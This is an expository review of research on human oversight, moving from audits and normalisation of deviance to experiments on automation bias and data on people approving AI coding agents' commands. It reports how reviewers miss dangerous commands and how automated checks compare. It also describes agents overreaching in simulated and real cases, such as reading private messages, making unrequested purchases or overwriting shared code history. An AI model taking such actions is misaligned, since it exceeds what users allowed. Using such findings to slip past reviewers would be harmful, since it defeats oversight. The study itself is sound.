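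At the hospital, an auditor samples 50 reports and finds a signature and a completed checklist on every one, but never opens a scan. The investigator later learns that the checklist takes 90 seconds of the four minutes the doctor has for each report, and that the hospital employs a compliance manager who tidies the files before each visit. Comparing the 50 drafts with their scans would have taken about three hours and 20 minutes, but would have required a radiologist.

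Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* acknowledges the extraordinary success of Power's thesis but disputes its diagnosis. Checking systems is also sensible up to a point. An auditor with no medical training could find the unread reports in the first version of the hospital example by asking for the software log. The same auditor would find nothing wrong in the version where doctors read every draft but can't see the scan.

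### Standards that shift one decision at a time

A control can also fail after years in which people took it seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. Vaughan went through NASA's documents and concluded that its managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule.

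The shuttle booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage on one. They investigated, calculated that the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they repeated these steps, each time starting from the risk they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from a safety standard.

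On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. They had a worrying pattern but no proof, and NASA's managers questioned their data as they would for any other technical argument. The manufacturer's managers then overruled their engineers. Vaughan argues that people caused the disaster mostly by following their organisation's normal way of working, so punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented it.

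Vaughan's theory is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because organisations constantly relax standards they judge too strict, and they are often right to do so. One way to distinguish learning from drift is to ask whether any result short of an accident would have led the group to tighten the standard again.

Suppose a hospital promises to suspend its AI tool for detecting bleeds if the tool ever misses one. In March it misses a tiny bleed, the patient recovers, and the hospital's AI committee exempts bleeds under 3 millimetres. In June it misses a 5-millimetre bleed, but the reviewing doctor notices. The committee takes this as evidence that review works and raises the limit to 6 millimetres. By December the limit is 10, so when the tool misses a 9-millimetre bleed and the patient dies, the exemption covers it. An investigator finds careful minutes, medical reasons for each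 change and no broken rule. She would notice how far the committee had moved only if she compared the December limit with the original promise.

### Pressure from cost and workload

Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to change them. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described daily work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary where accidents happen.

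People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Backup safeguards can make the boundary even harder to see. If a hospital has two checks and staff neglect one, usually no harm follows, because the other check still works. But the people responsible for the other check may be doing theirs less carefully for the same reason. Rasmussen thought that urging people to be careful would work only while somebody kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and help people learn to work near it.

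In a hypothetical hospital, a doctor has four hours a day to review 60 scans, or four minutes each. The number of scans then doubles, leaving two minutes each. Later, the doctor has to spend one of the four hours covering the ward telephone, which leaves 90 seconds per scan. Meanwhile, the night radiologists stop rereading head scans because a doctor is already checking them, and the doctor assumes the night team will catch anything she misses.

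The investigator finds no meeting at which anyone decided to weaken the rule, and every manager can justify their own change. The evidence that the rule weakened is in the log, where the time spent on each report falls month after month. If the last doctor to sign were disciplined, her successor would still have only 90 seconds for each report.

### Whether good habits can keep dangerous work safe

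Some organisations seem to resist these pressures. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley began studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in them treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They prepare to recover from surprises, and in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank.

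In one story from this literature, a sailor lost a tool on the deck of an aircraft carrier, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported it, and aircraft already in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched. The next day his commander praised him at a formal ceremony for reporting the loss, whereas the managers Meyer and Rowan describe avoid unwelcome information.

A hospital with these habits would record every bleed the tool missed, including those the doctors caught. It would have treated the 5-millimetre bleed in June as a warning about the tool, whereas the committee took it as proof that review worked. A junior radiographer who noticed something odd after a scanner update could suspend the tool without waiting for a senior doctor.

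Charles Perrow doubted that good organisational habits can always prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he identified two dangerous properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident, however good the staff are. Extra safeguards may not solve this, because they add parts that can interact.

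He also thought the two properties require incompatible kinds of management. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need immediate obedience to a central plan. The Berkeley researchers replied that carrier crews do both, following a strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to expertise when the pace rises.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. A safeguard had created the danger, as Perrow would expect, although an alert officer stopped the fighters by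 driving onto the runway. Sagan judged that the history as a whole favoured Perrow.

Neither theory is easy to test. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show that less reliable organisations lacked the same habits. Aircraft carriers also have money and time for constant training, more than most hospitals have. Perrow's supporters can attribute any long safe period to luck.

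The disagreement can be narrower for a particular system, though. If a hospital report can wait ten minutes for a doctor, the process has slack, and staff with good habits have time to catch errors. Suppose the hospital then connects the tool to its discharge system, so that a draft reporting no bleeding automatically sends the patient home. Perrow's theory suggests removing that connection before spending more on training the doctors.

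### How a rule for show can become real

Not all sociologists who study decoupling think symbolic rules are useless. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They observed that people who commit to keeping up an organisation's appearance also commit to making things work behind the scenes.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method largely for show. The agency hired people whose training made it look credible. These newcomers believed in the method, and as they gained influence the agency began to use it. De Bree and Stoopendaal call this process recoupling, the reverse of decoupling, and say that researchers know much less about it than about decoupling.

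Some formal structures work better than others. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which plans with specific hiring or promotion goals that employers had to answer for increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. A written rule therefore seems more likely to have an effect if it sets a goal that somebody outside the organisation can check.

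A doctor at the invented hospital could cite the rule when a manager asks her to sign 120 reports in three hours. An AI safety officer appointed to impress the insurer might insist on seeing the log. But if staff watch colleagues ignore the rule for years without consequence, they may conclude that the next rule is also for show.

### "Fictional human oversight" of AI

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to be under human supervision although the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

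This definition covers the doctor who sees only the draft and the doctor with 90 seconds per scan. It applies less well to doctors who simply don't open the scans, unless the hospital has made opening them impractical. Kasneci and Kasneci also describe a gradual process, similar to normalisation of deviance, in which people come to rely on a system more than the evidence justifies. They call this mismatch "calibration debt".

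One proposal is to test whether reviewers can change outcomes instead of counting completed reviews. An organisation would set a minimum time for each safety-critical decision, give reviewers access to the original evidence, and make one person responsible for the whole system. It would also decide in advance which failures would make it stop using the system. To find out whether review works, it would track the average time per case, how often reviewers override or escalate decisions, and how many planted errors they catch.

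The paper is a perspective piece, so it contains no estimate of how common fictional oversight is and no trial of these measures. Power's argument also applies to these measures. If the hospital sets a minimum of two minutes per report, a hurried doctor can leave each scan open for two minutes while she answers the phone. She would find it harder to fake a planted-error test, as long as she doesn't know which reports contain the errors and the hospital doesn't choose errors that are easy to spot.

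## Laboratory experiments on monitoring AI and accepting its advice

In a laboratory experiment, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know how many there are to catch. They can also change one thing at a time, such as how often a system fails or whether people see its advice before forming an opinion. But the experiments are less realistic, because volunteers usually work for only an hour or two, on cases where a missed error harms nobody.

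### Early experiments on watching and searching

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than the others did. People who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, as the attention theory predicts.

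*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment of the same design in more detail. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The system corrected 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low setting. Participants had to handle the remaining two or seven, with ten seconds to press the right key for each. They knew that the system was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, though the instructions also told them to focus on steering and fuel. After 40 minutes, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the catch rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

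Whether the constant setting was high or low made no significant difference. People whose system missed nearly half of the faults monitored it about as poorly as people whose system missed one in eight. People seem to have paid less attention when the system's performance was constant, even if it was poor. But with only about six people at each constant setting, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

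In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a similar simulation with 80 students to separate errors of omission from errors of commission. Some students had gauges and a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the events were easy to see. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

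Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in artificial X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses by people who had seen the target. A reviewer clicking through approvals could make the same kind of mistake, and an undo button would help only if the action had not already taken effect.

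### A tool that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined what happens when a tool starts well and then breaks down. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI tool for each. The researchers told participants that the tool had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations so that nine were correct in the first ten cases, six in the second ten, five in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired the sound of one heartbeat with the picture of another as an extra clue that something was wrong.

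Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Their listening did not get worse. Half of them recorded an answer before seeing each recommendation, and the accuracy of those initial answers did not change significantly. On the first ten cases, participants did worse than the 90% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. On the other 30, they did better than the tool but worse than people working unaided. People and tool together therefore never outperformed both the tool alone and unaided people, the two standards researchers use to judge such pairs.

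Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there, 58%, is also the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. Tossing a coin would have rejected 50%. Anyone who realised that the tool was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the tool had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so.

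People can evidently correct a tool's individual errors without noticing that the tool has broken. A hospital's safety staff would have to find such a fault in the log of doctors' overrides, because few doctors would know to report it.

Asking participants to answer before they see the recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it made no overall difference. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Scores varied so widely within these groups of 24 that chance could plausibly explain the gap. The result is therefore better evidence that cognitive forcing did not help than that it did harm.

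One possible reason is that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. Among those who answered first, confidence in their initial answers fell as the tool got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own judgment before doubting the AI. Confidence started to fall a little earlier than trust in the tool, but over the whole experiment both fell by just over a third of a point on a five-point scale.

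A larger experiment gives contrary evidence on when to show people advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool. People who saw the tool's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, and even physicians did so. The skin tool explained its reasoning in fluent prose, whereas the heart tool gave a one-word verdict. An explanation may be harder to set aside once someone has read it, so forming one's own view first could matter more with a chatbot than with a simple classifier, though neither experiment tested this directly.

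The two studies also differ on experience. In the skin study, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference. However, 37.5% of their participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, so the study could have revealed only a large advantage. The heart-sound results are best read as describing junior doctors.

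The skin tool's explanations raised the accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)).

### Wrong advice among right advice

A chatbot that gives mostly good advice and some bad is more common than one that is wrong about everything, and its user has to tell which advice is which. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference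 material. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on a scale that rewarded sound reasoning as well as the right diagnosis. Those who received wrong advice in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the second group was as accurate as the first on the three cases with good advice, its accuracy on the other three must have been about 62%.

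So the physicians rejected many of the errors, but 20 hours of training did not enable them to reject the rest. The experiment cannot show how much of the damage was automation bias, because it had no group working without AI. Some physicians may have misdiagnosed a case because the chatbot misled them. Others may have ignored its bad advice and still been wrong because the case was hard and they lacked the help that the first group had, which would not be automation bias.

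In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They sent 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among the less specialised physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% were wrong both times.

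Two cases per person are too few to show that some physicians are gullible and others are not. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would reject both and a quarter would reject neither, which is close to what happened. The split could therefore come mostly from luck and from differences between the X-rays. To identify its most careful reviewers, an employer would need to test each reviewer with many more than two planted errors.

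Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that the studies in which reliance on AI impaired performance are mostly single or limited. These studies show that wrong advice can mislead trained people and that training does not reliably prevent this, but not how large or lasting the effect is in a clinic.

### Advice that is biased

A recommendation can also do harm without being wrong about any one person. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring software that favours one racial group. They gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers matched these four CVs for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. The fifth candidate was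 plainly unqualified.

Each participant made one choice without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with even-handed recommendations, participants favoured neither group. When the simulated AI was moderately biased, at levels measured in real language models, participants' preferences matched its bias almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the AI preferred White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants then preferred the recommended group for well-paid jobs about 90% of the time, whichever group it was.

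The 90% refers to choices, not candidates. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified people, so the most lopsided choice possible was two from one group and one from the other. When 90% of choices favoured White candidates, about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others would have got an interview, which makes the second rate 58% of the first. It would have been 50% if participants had copied the AI every time, and the two rates would have been about equal without AI, so participants removed only a small part of the bias.

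A low opinion of the AI's recommendations gave participants limited protection against being influenced by them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor quality were still about 45% less likely to prefer White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other group. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

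Following this AI harmed the candidates it passed over, but not the recruiters. All four candidates were equally good, so a recruiter with four minutes lost nothing by letting the software break the tie. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once, so nobody could have noticed a moderate preference that shows up only over dozens of decisions. To detect such a preference, an employer would need someone to check the totals.

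In 345 of the 2,300 trials, participants picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were barely reading. Wilson and colleagues discarded those trials, but careless participants may have followed the AI in the trials that remained. They also dropped another 429 trials, mostly because of an error in the recommendation rates, leaving 1,526.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also err by overriding an AI that is right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) uses the term algorithm aversion for a preference for human judgment even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even after seeing it outperform a person. A reviewer with this tendency raises false alarms, which her employer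 may mistake for diligence.

People's opinions of an algorithm are a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. In the X-ray experiment, human experts had written all the advice, but half of the physicians believed that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but their diagnoses were about as accurate under either label, and wrong advice misled them just as much.

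Some well-meant overrides reduce accuracy. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment with 292 students at the Swiss university ETH. The students predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test, using short profiles and an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. Students who could adjust the estimate were more willing to use the model and more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments lowered accuracy. They were less likely to adjust estimates that were far off than estimates that were nearly right, and when they did adjust the worst ones, they changed them less.

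The students had little information by which to judge the estimates, which may explain what appears to be a complete failure of oversight. A short profile may contain nothing to show that a particular estimate is 40 places too high. Sterz and colleagues would say the students lacked epistemic access. A reviewer in that position can only add noise to the estimates, however hard she tries.

People may also accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively, and this tendency was about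 equally strong whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

A later round with civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits, partly on an algorithm's advice, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. The hiring experiment also gives little support for selective adherence, because participants followed severely biased recommendations about as often when they contradicted racial stereotypes as when they matched them. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, the result was the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. Stereotypical bias shifted their choices by about 4% and counter-stereotypical bias by 49%, perhaps because they recognised only the familiar kind as bias.

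A moderate approval rate can hide selective adherence. A manager who sees a reviewer override a third of the recommendations may conclude that the reviewer is exercising judgment. But if she overrides them mainly to spare people from her own group, her review adds a bias that the software did not have.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, so that studies with different scales can be compared. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

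On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two of the examples below come from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. Sánchez reports the third, a randomised trial of physicians using the language model GPT-4.

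| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can identify 81% of birds unaided will often notice when the AI mislabels one, but someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has no such basis for overruling it. The physicians, puzzlingly, had access to a model that scored 92% and gained almost nothing from it. They left most of its good answers unused, so more deference would have raised their scores.

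Showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answers, two popular remedies, had no significant effect across the experiments. The effect of combining people and AI did depend on the type of task. Performance fell when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as reviewers usually do when they approve or reject something. The estimate for creating text or images was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to rule out zero.

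These experiments tested AI from 2023 or earlier. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so human changes probably lower its accuracy more often than they did then. The meta-analysis cannot show whether people who lower the AI's average accuracy still prevent its worst errors.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and offered a more hopeful interpretation. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which of the participants' answers were right, so they had almost no chance to discover where the AI was weak. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

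When people received feedback, the combination did somewhat better, with an estimated *g* of 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Until people have seen which explanations turn out to be wrong, an explanation may do no more than persuade them. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

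Their objection is fair to the participants, but some real jobs also lack feedback. Although a bird-watcher can look up the answer, a recruiter never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed, and a reviewer who approves a harmful command may not find out for weeks. In such jobs, the pessimistic figure could be more accurate.

### How the laboratory distorts the results

Researchers rely on experiments partly because real records are hard to get. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the hiring study, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that privacy concerns make access to hiring data "almost impossible". So it is worth estimating how each artificial feature of an experiment changes the result.

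Errors are far more common in these experiments than in real use. A quarter of the X-ray suggestions were wrong, as were half of the chatbot's recommendations and, over the whole session, half of the heart tool's. The luggage experiment suggests that people miss more errors when errors are rare, so they probably catch a larger share in the laboratory than they would in real use. The experiments probably also overstate the total damage. In the chatbot trial, where half of the advice was wrong, the planted errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong and each error did the same damage, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 percentage points.

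The heart tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% in 40 cases, and most participants still didn't report it. A real tool's accuracy might fall more slowly, for example from 96% to 91% over a year, which would be harder for an individual doctor to notice. But doctors would hear about some of the patients the tool got wrong, which might eventually alert them.

Low stakes probably make people less careful than they would be at work, since a wrong answer about a recording harms nobody. This would make the experiments too pessimistic. But volunteers also know that a researcher is scoring every answer, which few reviewers experience, and that makes them more careful. How much real stakes help also depends on who bears them. A surgeon may lose her patient and her licence, while someone approving an AI agent's commands may lose very little from a mistake that badly harms their employer, which makes their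 situation closer to a laboratory volunteer's.

Short sessions understate the problems of fading skills and of complacency after months of good results, because neither has time to develop. They also understate what an experienced user could do, because participants have little time to learn how a tool tends to behave. Much can still change within one session. In the flight-simulator experiments, the two groups were about equally good at catching failures at first, and the difference between them emerged during the session.

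Most of the medical experiments gave people a single task in a quiet place. People found it easy to watch the gauges until they also had to steer, so the medical experiments probably overstate how well a doctor would do on a busy ward. But a doctor could also get help by examining the patient, looking at earlier results or asking a colleague, while the volunteers with headphones had only a recording and a few facts about the patient.

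The absence of colleagues could affect the results in either direction, since colleagues may catch each other's errors or leave the checking to each other. Expecting to justify a decision to someone else probably helps, and some experiments have found that it reduces automation bias. Most of the volunteers described here never had to explain an answer to anyone, so reviewers in workplaces that require explanations may be somewhat more careful than these results suggest.

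## A trial and usage records of people approving AI agents' actions

Coding agents produce unusually good records of how people review AI, because the software can log each request and each click. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the US company Anthropic, can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it reads files without asking, but asks for approval before changing a file or running most commands.

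Anthropic's documentation includes an example prompt titled "Bash command", after the program that runs typed commands. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can answer no or choose one of three options that let the command run: yes, yes and don't ask again for this kind of command, or yes and switch to automatic checking.

Codex, a competing agent from OpenAI, works inside a restricted area of the computer called a sandbox and needs permission only to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted someone.

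A short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 public reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt contained too little information about what the command would do.

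### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

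Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers' figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are reliably careful.

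Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. The decline may also be partly due to differences between testers. Those who read every prompt slowly see fewer of them, so those who reached 50 may have been clicking quickly from the start. Separating the two explanations would require planting dangerous commands both early and late in the same person's session.

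Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most plans. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers refused harmless ones. The closest available figure is the 3% of permission prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject, and most prompts are probably for harmless commands. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one.

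As in other experiments, low stakes may have lowered the catch rate, while being evaluated and seeing unusually frequent dangerous commands may have raised it. Nobody has measured these effects. Even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would stop about 54%, still well below the automated check's rate. The finding that the automated check catches more than people do is therefore more reliable than the exact catch rate.

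It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but, according to Willison (2026), as developers in its chart. Testers who didn't understand the commands would have approved some of them through lack of knowledge, even if they read them closely.

### A higher catch rate in a different trial

The closest independent experiment found that people caught far more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

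The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart.

Their task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Participants had also just answered questions about when an assistant should spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered most.

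The actions were also milder than a dangerous command. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, so some of the approvals Yan counted as missed overreach were probably reasonable choices.

### What a person adds to an automated check

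An organisation that doesn't fully trust an automated check may also have a person approve every action, hoping that the person and the check will each catch what the other misses. Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate how much the person adds. Testers stopped six commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
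|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could block a command, the two together would stop 943, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the check would catch alone, and 76 points more than a person would catch alone.

Testers stopped six of the 116 commands the check missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16, or 13.6%. A result as low as six would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so people and the check probably tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some didn't look harmful as written. Multiplying the two miss rates to plan a combined system would suggest that 9.5% of dangerous commands would get through, but 10.4% did.

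Shared blind spots are only part of the problem, because a second layer that catches so little can't add much, however different its mistakes are. Even 16 extra catches would have raised the combined rate to only about 90.5%.

The figure of 943 also holds only if a person can't overrule the check. In another group in Yan's trial, an AI model let routine actions through and referred the others to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The 44 participants in this group had the final say, and they approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. The prompts described the actions but included no warning. If Anthropic's testers had been able to overrule its check and had made the same choices, only the 137 commands that both the testers and the check stopped would have been blocked. A warning that the check had flagged an action would probably make people more careful, but neither trial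 tested that.

People may contribute more when the danger depends on what the user wanted, because users know their own intentions better than any model can infer them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than an employee intended. The check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, an employee who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. However, employees refused only some of the 52 actions at the time, and others were discovered later, so the test doesn't show how many of the nine a person would have stopped.

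### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. Its earlier article gave 93%. The increase could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent now makes fewer bad requests, or that the company counted differently.

A high approval rate doesn't show carelessness if most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts is probably the case. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex assesses every request it receives, yet Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of them in the company's own use, a higher rate than the one Anthropic reads as a sign of inattention.

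Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This suggests that users don't simply accept whatever an agent puts in front of them. They seem willing to read and object when they can see what is at stake.

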